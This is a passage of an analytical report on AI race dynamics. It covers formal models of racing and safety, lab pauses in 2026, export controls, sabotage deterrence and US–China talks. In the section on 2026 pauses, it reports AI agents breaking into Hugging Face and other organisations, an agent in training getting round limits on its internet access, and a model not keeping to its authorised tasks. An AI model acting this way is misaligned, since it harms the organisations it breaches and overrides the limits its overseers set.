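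*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite, that small improvements in security should encourage racing because they let the winner keep more of the prize. It compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, few would invest in training one, because nobody would profit. If theft were impossible, the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else, so all sides would have a huge incentive to race.

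In the contest models, protection against theft and copying preserves the gap between the two sides, which discourages both from spending on the race. It also raises the value of winning, which encourages both to spend. As in Koubi's account of imitation, spending can therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. If the two sides are level, there is no gap to preserve, so protection only raises the value of winning and both spend more.

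*Hot Take* also points out a problem with its own argument. If fear of theft discouraged investment, investors should be reluctant to fund AGI with today's security, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. Investors may expect to earn their money back before a thief catches up, or they may not take theft seriously. Either way, better security would not make them invest much more, so the prize effect is probably weak for companies currently. It could be stronger for governments, which care more about a lasting military advantage.

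The effect on the laggard is less certain. A rival that can no longer steal must do more of its own research or fall further behind, and a government that considers AI vital to its survival may well choose the research. Secrecy also hides the size of the lead, so a Chinese government that can't see inside American companies might misjudge the race, as Americans did during the supposed "missile gap". American officials can more easily judge Chinese progress because, as *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes, most of China's known leading models are open-weight.

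Forethought's argument seems the stronger of the two for a developer or country that is already well ahead, because theft would erase most of its lead. But the argument depends on a leader with time to spare using some of it to slow down. Forethought doubts that a single national project would do this. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, it might find pausing politically harder, even with a longer lead.

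## AI developers: whether a lead buys safety

A developer that is well ahead can hold back a finished model for more testing, or it can start on the next one sooner and extend its lead. Amodei assumes developers would choose the testing when he says that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead. Formal models of AI races give different results on this question, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about what a lead is good for.

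### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

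A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so the team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI would be safe. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

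s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety at e = 1 | Leader's safety at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose a higher level, a rival that dropped all precautions would overtake it. Halving enmity to e = 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6. The second team could then win by choosing 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because winning at that level and letting the leader win are both worth 0.3 to it.

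In this model, a leader uses its whole lead for safety and still wins. But nobody knows how many months of delay a given amount of safety requires, so the formula can't be used to predict how safe a developer six months ahead would be.

A longer lead may also make the laggard more careful. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a technology before they have learned to control its risks. A very hostile laggard that is close behind will cut corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. A weaker or less hostile laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

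### When teams can't see each other's progress

A team that knows only its own capability can't adjust its safety to its lead. Armstrong and colleagues analyze this case and another where teams don't know even their own capability, perhaps because nobody knows how hard the AI will be to build. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

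| | Teams know all capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety, capabilities 0.8 and 0.5, e = 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Leader's safety, capabilities 0.8 and 0.1, e = 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average risk of disaster, e = 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Average risk of disaster, e = 0.5 | 42% | 56% | 0% |

Full information improves safety when the leader is far ahead, because the leader can see that it has room for caution, but it reduces safety when the teams are close. On average, safety is highest when teams have no information at all, which Armstrong and colleagues present as an example of knowledge that does harm. AI developers today have partial information about their rivals. Public test scores show how good a rival's released models are, but not what it is testing in private.

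### When developers can respond to each other

The teams in that model choose their safety once, but real developers can speed up or slow down after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

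The simplest version has a constant risk, λ, anywhere above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the risk. If both stay level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β) but they face no risk. Pacing is better for both when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Below that limit, two firms that are level can't sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing. A firm that slows down when its rival never does also falls behind, so it slows down only if λ is above a higher limit, (1 − g)α. Between the two limits, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

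A longer lead can make the leader less willing to slow down in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh don't state this as a result, but it follows from their payoffs. The table uses values from one of their examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), which put the limits of the range at 0.5 and 1. The risk is constant at 0.9. The leader starts at the safety threshold, and its rival races until it catches up and then joins in pacing.

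| Leader's profit as a multiple of its rival's | Value to the leader of pacing | Value to the leader of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 1.3 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 2.5 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 4.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The further ahead the leader is, the longer it loses ground before its rival catches up and the two start pacing together. Once the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival, it does better by racing. If the risk, measured as a multiple of the leader's current profit, were above 1, the leader would slow down however large its lead.

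The two models differ in how a lead benefits the leader. In the older model, a lead matters only for finishing first, so the leader can use any surplus to be more cautious. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a lead brings in profit every day, so a leader that lets its rival catch up loses profit. AI companies sell their models, so the second assumption is more realistic for them today. The first might fit a race to a single decisive system.

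Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information. If firms can hide new models until release, one of them can secretly speed up and build a lasting lead before the other responds. In the example above, pacing breaks down once a secret lead could earn a firm about 2.5 times as much as its rival. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, similarly finds that a firm gains little by continuing after its rival has stopped if the firms detect each other's decisions quickly. Knowing a rival's position is dangerous when it only tempts a team to cut corners, but it helps if two firms can use it to check that both are holding back.

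### More competitors, and one company's restraint

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with maximum enmity and full information, the average risk of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five, because the top two are usually closer together when there are more teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all race even though each expects to end up worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

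In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources may make AGI safer, since each firm can fund both speed and safety. This result is about all firms becoming richer together, though a leader that is richer than its rivals might also be able to fund both.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think a company that credibly commits to more caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates that this effect is modest. In Gan's model, three identical labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The model covers the period from AI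 that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab holds back, the others respond | – | 57% |
| A common rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the labs' combined payoff. When one lab adopts it alone, the other two cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls by about a quarter as much as it would if all three adopted it. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the strength of competition that makes the labs race at that speed, so comparing the rows is more informative than any single figure. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%.

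The labs in Gan's model start level, so the paper has no result about leads, but its formula for the prize gives a rough idea of their effect. Finishing one month earlier improves a lab's odds enough to raise its expected payoff by 2.5% if all three labs are level, 2.4% if it is already six months ahead, 2.1% if a year ahead and 0.6% if three years ahead. On these numbers, a lead of several months would barely weaken the incentive to hurry.

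### An experiment on being ahead

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in an AI development race. The experiment paired up 338 participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the risk rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

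The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the findings below are suggestive and need a new experiment to confirm them.

The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high. A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

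Being ahead had a weaker effect. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, which would lower a 50% chance to 43%. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis ignores what participants did in the first round. If a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the effect disappeared, and the estimates imply a slight increase in Unsafe choices as the lead grew.

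Leads in this game also came from taking risks. A player could get one step ahead only by choosing Unsafe two more times than the opponent, so the players in front included many who already preferred Unsafe. A better test would give some players a head start at random. Players also bore their risks alone, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone, which should make real developers somewhat more careful than these players.

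*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports similar games played by language models. The models differed in how they reacted to being ahead or behind, and the researchers call these findings exploratory.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Anthropic has made a lead an explicit condition for pausing. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is consistent with Δ/e, under which a team without a lead takes no safety precautions.

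Both Anthropic and OpenAI did hold back some of their work later that year.

| Developer | What came first | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks |
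| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got round limits on its internet access | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | The model's planned October release |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The September entries come from reports by the Press Trust of India and Reuters. The Associated Press instead attributed OpenAI's September pause to the company's agents having probed American government websites over the summer.

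OpenAI also tightened its controls because of what a model could do. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities.

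A growing lead does not explain the timing of these pauses. In early September, Artificial Analysis gave the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same score, 53. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, scored 58. OpenAI announced its widest pause within days, just after falling behind on that index. Meta, whose models did not top these rankings, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to its head, Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic held back some training in August without a clear lead over OpenAI, and in doing so went further than its new policy seems to require. However, these halts were partial, and the policy concerns pausing development as a whole.

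The timing of the pauses fits signs of danger much better than the size of a developer's lead. The pauses followed break-ins, failed tests or a new level of hacking ability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms start to hold back when the risk rises past a limit, even if none is ahead. The incidents showed developers that they had underestimated the danger, though they probably did not make the AI models more dangerous.

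The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from that of danger, since the same incidents caused both. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely culprits, so OpenAI could hardly have ignored it. But Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of the attack only in September, after the first pause had ended, and President Trump pushed the other way, promising never to "stifle" AI. Some of the pressure came from inside the industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies supporting a slowdown.

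Time is the main loss that outsiders can measure. If the August pause delayed OpenAI's next model by the full two weeks, it used up 5% to 8% of a six-to-nine-month American lead over China. OpenAI had no comparable lead over Anthropic, so it could have lost first place in the United States in the same two weeks. The two companies' willingness to accept such losses is some evidence that they took the danger seriously. The delay was also short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

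### Pacing the frontier and the White House Accord

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions can catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the speed of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do so too.

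Using outside evaluators reduces a developer's lead only slightly, which may be why both companies could promise to do it without waiting for anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator who tracks a company's unreleased models would still help, by shortening the time in which the company could secretly race ahead and so making it easier for others to hold back. Coordinating on speed would reduce a developer's lead much more, and no company can do it alone.

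On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan's model suggests that such an accord would raise safety investment without slowing the race. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. Each lab would then also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, because safety work makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety share would reduce that chance to 4%. The model probably exaggerates the increase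 in research, because its labs get nothing from serving customers and can take all the extra computing power from them, whereas a real company would lose its revenue.

### The case that leaders use a lead to go faster

A lead may be worth most to a developer that keeps developing at full speed. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead that stays the same in months grows in capability. On Gan's full-speed path, capability rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months, but the second half of that rise takes only the last three. If two labs follow this path three months apart, the first is ahead by 0.04 when the second starts, and by 0.5 when the first finishes. A leader that expects this has a strong reason not to spend its three months on tests at the start.

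A temporary lead might also become permanent. In RAND's model of two economies competing over AGI, gaps in technology, use and computing hardware can reinforce one another until the follower finds it hard to compete. The prospect of a lasting advantage makes winning more valuable, which raises spending in the basic contest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper on whether states would agree to a moratorium, describes a 2026 model of this choice in which states may prefer to race when everyone knows how much capability superintelligence requires. The front-runner can then be nearly sure of winning, whereas uncertainty leaves both sides at risk of losing.

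Leading countries have so far behaved more like racers. Standard investment theory predicts that actors facing great uncertainty will wait. *The Suicide Region*, by Tan, notes that the United States and China are instead increasing their investment in AI, even though both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a contest in which each side moves early to preempt the other. Anthropic likewise kept releasing models after Amodei's essay called for slowing down. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared and had released Claude Fable 5.2 by November. A launch is weak evidence about pace, since the company had trained Opus 5.5 before the essay came out.

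None of this shows what a developer would do with a long lead, because no developer had one in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were months ahead of Chinese companies but roughly level with each other. If a company slowed down alone, whether out of caution or because its security measures slowed research, an American competitor would overtake it before a Chinese one did. American developers could therefore use most of their lead over China for caution only if they slowed down together.

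## How rivals respond to a leading AI developer or state

American developers can use some of the US lead over China to be more cautious, but how much they can use depends partly on what their rivals do in the meantime. A rival can work harder, give its models away, join forces with others, threaten the leader's data centres or negotiate. Some of these options are open only to governments.

### Where companies differ from states

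Unlike states, which deal with one another in anarchy, an AI company operates under domestic law. Courts enforce its contracts, a government can regulate it, customers can leave it and investors can refuse it money. A company can also survive failure more easily than a state can. If a company loses the race, a competitor may buy it and its engineers will find other work, whereas a state that falls far behind a hostile one may lose its independence.

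Companies can also own part of a competitor. Google has invested in Anthropic, so it gains something even if Anthropic's models beat its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this stake would count as lower enmity, which lets the leader take more precautions and still win. Trade gives the United States and China some interest in each other's prosperity, but neither could expect a share of the other's military advantage.

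These protections apply only within a country's borders. An American company can sue a competitor for stealing its secrets, but a court order won't stop a foreign intelligence agency. Regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but this too is hard to achieve between sovereign states (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

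| Mechanism | Between companies in one country | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Contest incentives | Strong, because revenue depends on being ahead | Strong if governments expect a military advantage |
| Deterring challengers | Possible through low prices and early purchases of chips, within competition law | Possible through export controls as well as arms |
| Interests that widen with power | Weak, since a company does not defend its markets by force | Strong if allies come to depend on the leader's AI |
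| Cost of keeping order | Small, because the government does most of it | Larger, since no one else will pay |
| Balancing | Partnerships, mergers, free models, lobbying | Domestic chips, alliances, theft, threats of force |

### China's effort to catch up

China is mainly trying to build up its own strength, and its weak point is advanced chips. Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that power can't make up for missing chips and memory. China's supply of researchers is also less of an advantage than it seems. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Qian is arguing against American fears of China, but these figures suggest that China would struggle to turn a short American pause into a lead.

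American policy tries to keep chips scarce for Chinese companies. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip they can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the US Commerce Department also restricted their ability to rent computing power from advanced chips in other countries' data centres. In the earlier illustration of deterrence, such controls raise the fixed cost of competing. If that cost rose from 16 to 36, the minimum the leader would have to spend to keep a challenger out would fall from 36 to 16.

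However, controls may strengthen the rival later. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the reason, China is accepting slower progress now so that it won't depend on American chips later. Once it has paid for its own factories, American controls will deter it much less. But Bessent was defending the controls, and Chinese companies may have ordered few H200s partly because they could rent better chips abroad.

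It isn't clear that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. (The Trump administration uses the same word for AI in general.) Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also take the US decision to allow H200 sales as a sign that the government has not consistently raced, though the November restrictions weaken this second point. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. In that case, the leader would be spending to stay ahead of China partly because its own claims had helped provoke China to race.

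### Giving models away

A developer that can't match the leader can make the lead less profitable by publishing its own model's weights. The best open-weight models from any country are only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose a customer would pay $100 a month for the leader's model if there were no alternative, and each month of progress adds $5 to what a model is worth. If a free model is four months behind and costs as much to run, the leader can charge only $20 above running costs.

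A two-month pause would then cut that margin from $20 to $10, because the free models would keep improving. Without a free alternative, the leader could charge $110 after two months of progress, or $100 if it paused. The pause costs $10 in both cases, but that is half the leader's margin with a free rival and about a tenth without one. Open release therefore leaves the leader's incentive to race unchanged but removes much of the income that funds racing and safety work. A laggard loses much less by releasing its model openly, since few customers would have paid much for it anyway.

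Free models also reduce the value of some protective security. A criminal group that stole the leader's best model would have a model only four months ahead of those it could download. The leader would still need to guard its unpublished methods from a state that could use them to train a better model.

### Coalitions of countries and companies

Weaker countries can combine their armies against a leading state, but their AI models don't add up in the same way. If five countries each train a model half as capable as the leader's, their best model is still only half as capable. To build a better one, they would have to pool their chips, money and engineers in one project and agree on who controls it. If each has 10 units of computing power and the leader has 60, the coalition would have at most 50, or 25 if disagreements wasted half of it.

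A middle power may gain more by threatening to withhold something the leader needs. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and South Korea makes much of the memory. But all three countries depend on American protection, so threatening to cut off supplies would be risky.

The leader's behaviour affects how much others want an alternative. In November President Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that he had not yet discussed this with his advisers. Such a ban would keep more computing power at home but give allies a reason to look for another supplier. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, has been more reassuring, saying that Asian governments did not have to take sides between the United States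 and China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

Companies can ally more easily than states, because courts will enforce their agreements. Two smaller developers can share a data centre or merge, though competition law limits what the largest companies can do. A merger would give the leader a stronger competitor, but it might still make the race safer, since in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model firms put more of their resources into safety when there are fewer of them.

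### Threats of sabotage

A state that can't catch up may threaten to stop the leader. In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, described a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In it, each state holds back from seeking an unbeatable advantage through superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the project, with physical attack as a last resort.

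MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter one another by threatening to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that retaliation is not MAIM's main deterrent. A rival has to stop the project before it succeeds, so it needs to know how far the project has progressed.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would restrain a leader. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the red lines for AI development are unclear and that no one could monitor them, and it questions whether sabotage could hold back a rival's progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that a state might be unable to tell who had sabotaged it and might have no good way to retaliate. These objections are serious because a threat restrains the leader only if the leader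 knows which actions would trigger an attack and believes its rival would notice them.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, rivals will threaten sabotage whether or not any government adopts MAIM as a policy, and governments can only try to make those threats less dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. More openness would make monitoring easier, but two governments willing to open their data centres to each other could probably agree on limits directly and would have less need for threats.

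MAIM also conflicts with strong security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security would have to keep models away from criminals and terrorists but be weak enough for states to watch and sabotage one another's projects. On RAND's scale, that probably means stopping at SL3 or SL4, although a developer far ahead would want SL5.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides. They warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. A leader that spends more on security could therefore increase the risk of war even as it reduces the risk of theft.

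### Whether a longer lead makes rivals desperate

The usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states want to survive and understand what is at stake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that racing would be extremely dangerous. If China's leaders share these assumptions, they will see an American project close to success as a threat to their country's survival and may attack before it is finished.

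Better security does not solve this problem, because China has more reason to attack if it can't keep pace by stealing the American work. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival to race. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's energy use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

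A simple illustration shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose a rival has a chance w of winning the race and would lose D if the leader won. An attack would stop the leader's project with probability s. The attack then saves the rival an expected

s × (1 − w) × D

| Rival's chance of winning (w) | D = 100, s = 0.5 | D = 40, s = 0.5 | D = 100, s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
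| 30% | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 45 | 18 | 27 |

If the rival loses 30 by attacking, it attacks only in the first column, once its chance of winning falls below 40%. A longer lead makes an attack more tempting in every column, but it leads to war only if losing would be disastrous for the rival and the attack has a good chance of working.

Both conditions are uncertain. Katzke and Futerman say a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also require a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

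Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly went to war, though the players didn't face the risk of losing their own cities, as they would in a real war.

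A lead of six to nine months in commercial models doesn't meet these conditions. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological advantage, which they think the United States can pursue without a race, from an attempt to build superintelligence first. Their warning would become much more relevant if the leader's AI began to improve quickly without human help, because the rival could then expect a small lead to become decisive.

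### Whether a longer lead makes rivals bargain

The contest models suggest the opposite, since a laggard with little chance of winning spends less. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would also let the United States negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to reach superintelligence before China launched a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

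A rival's reaction probably depends on what it expects the leader to do with its lead. In the table above, a rival that believed a promise cutting its loss from 100 to 40 would not attack even if its chance of winning were only 10%. Colby describes such a policy. The Korea Times quotes him as insisting on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific while denying that the United States seeks the "strangulation of China" or regime change, and leaving room for a deal. But as a leader's lead grows, its promises become harder to believe, because less would stop it from breaking them.

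Katzke and Futerman treat the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a side thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, its expected payoff is 10t from holding back and 1 + t from racing, so it holds back if t is above 1/9, or about 11%.

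A long lead could raise the amount of trust the leader needs before it holds back. If it expected a payoff of 9 from racing alone instead of 2, it would hold back only if its trust, t, were above 50%. If it expected more than 10, it would always race, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the risks of losing control keep that payoff low even for a winner.

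Verification can make up for a lack of trust. In another example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control, but sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections lowered China's chance below 10%, the United States would hold back instead.

### The US–China AI dialogue

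The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI without agreeing to slow down. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to hold a new round of safety talks. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In September the two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ little except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

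Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover good ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting, he announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance.

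Competition continued alongside the talks. The American chip restrictions came three days before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leader gives up very little in an agreement about who gives orders in war, because it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

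China's willingness to talk is consistent with the view that a lead makes rivals bargain. But China is also building its own chips, and a government that is behind has good reason to do both. The talks could matter more if they produced the kind of inspection Katzke and Futerman describe. By early December the two militaries were still working slowly on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which would be much less intrusive.

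### What the leader would have to pay for

| Rivals' response | Racing spending | Protective security | Safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips and faster research | Rises as the gap closes | Rises, to protect methods the rival could now use | Falls if there is less time for tests |
| Open-weight release | Same incentive, but less income to pay for it | Less reason to keep models from criminals, but methods still need guarding | Harder to fund, and pauses cost more |
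| Coalitions | Rises if the coalition becomes a serious competitor | More to secure supplies of chips and memory | Could rise if members set common standards |
| Threats of sabotage | Falls if deterrence works, or rises to pay for spare data centres if it doesn't | Rises sharply, unless the leader stays open to inspection | Could rise if both sides slow down |
| Preparations for a preventive attack | Rises if the leader hurries to finish | Rises most, to defend data centres and Taiwan | Falls if the leader hurries |
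| Negotiated restraint | Falls | Some money goes to inspections | Rises |

An AI company can pay for guards, isolated servers and longer tests, but it can't defend a data centre against missiles, protect chip factories in Taiwan or promise China that the United States will not abuse its lead. If rivals move from competing in the market to threatening force, the company's government will bear much of the cost of the company's lead.
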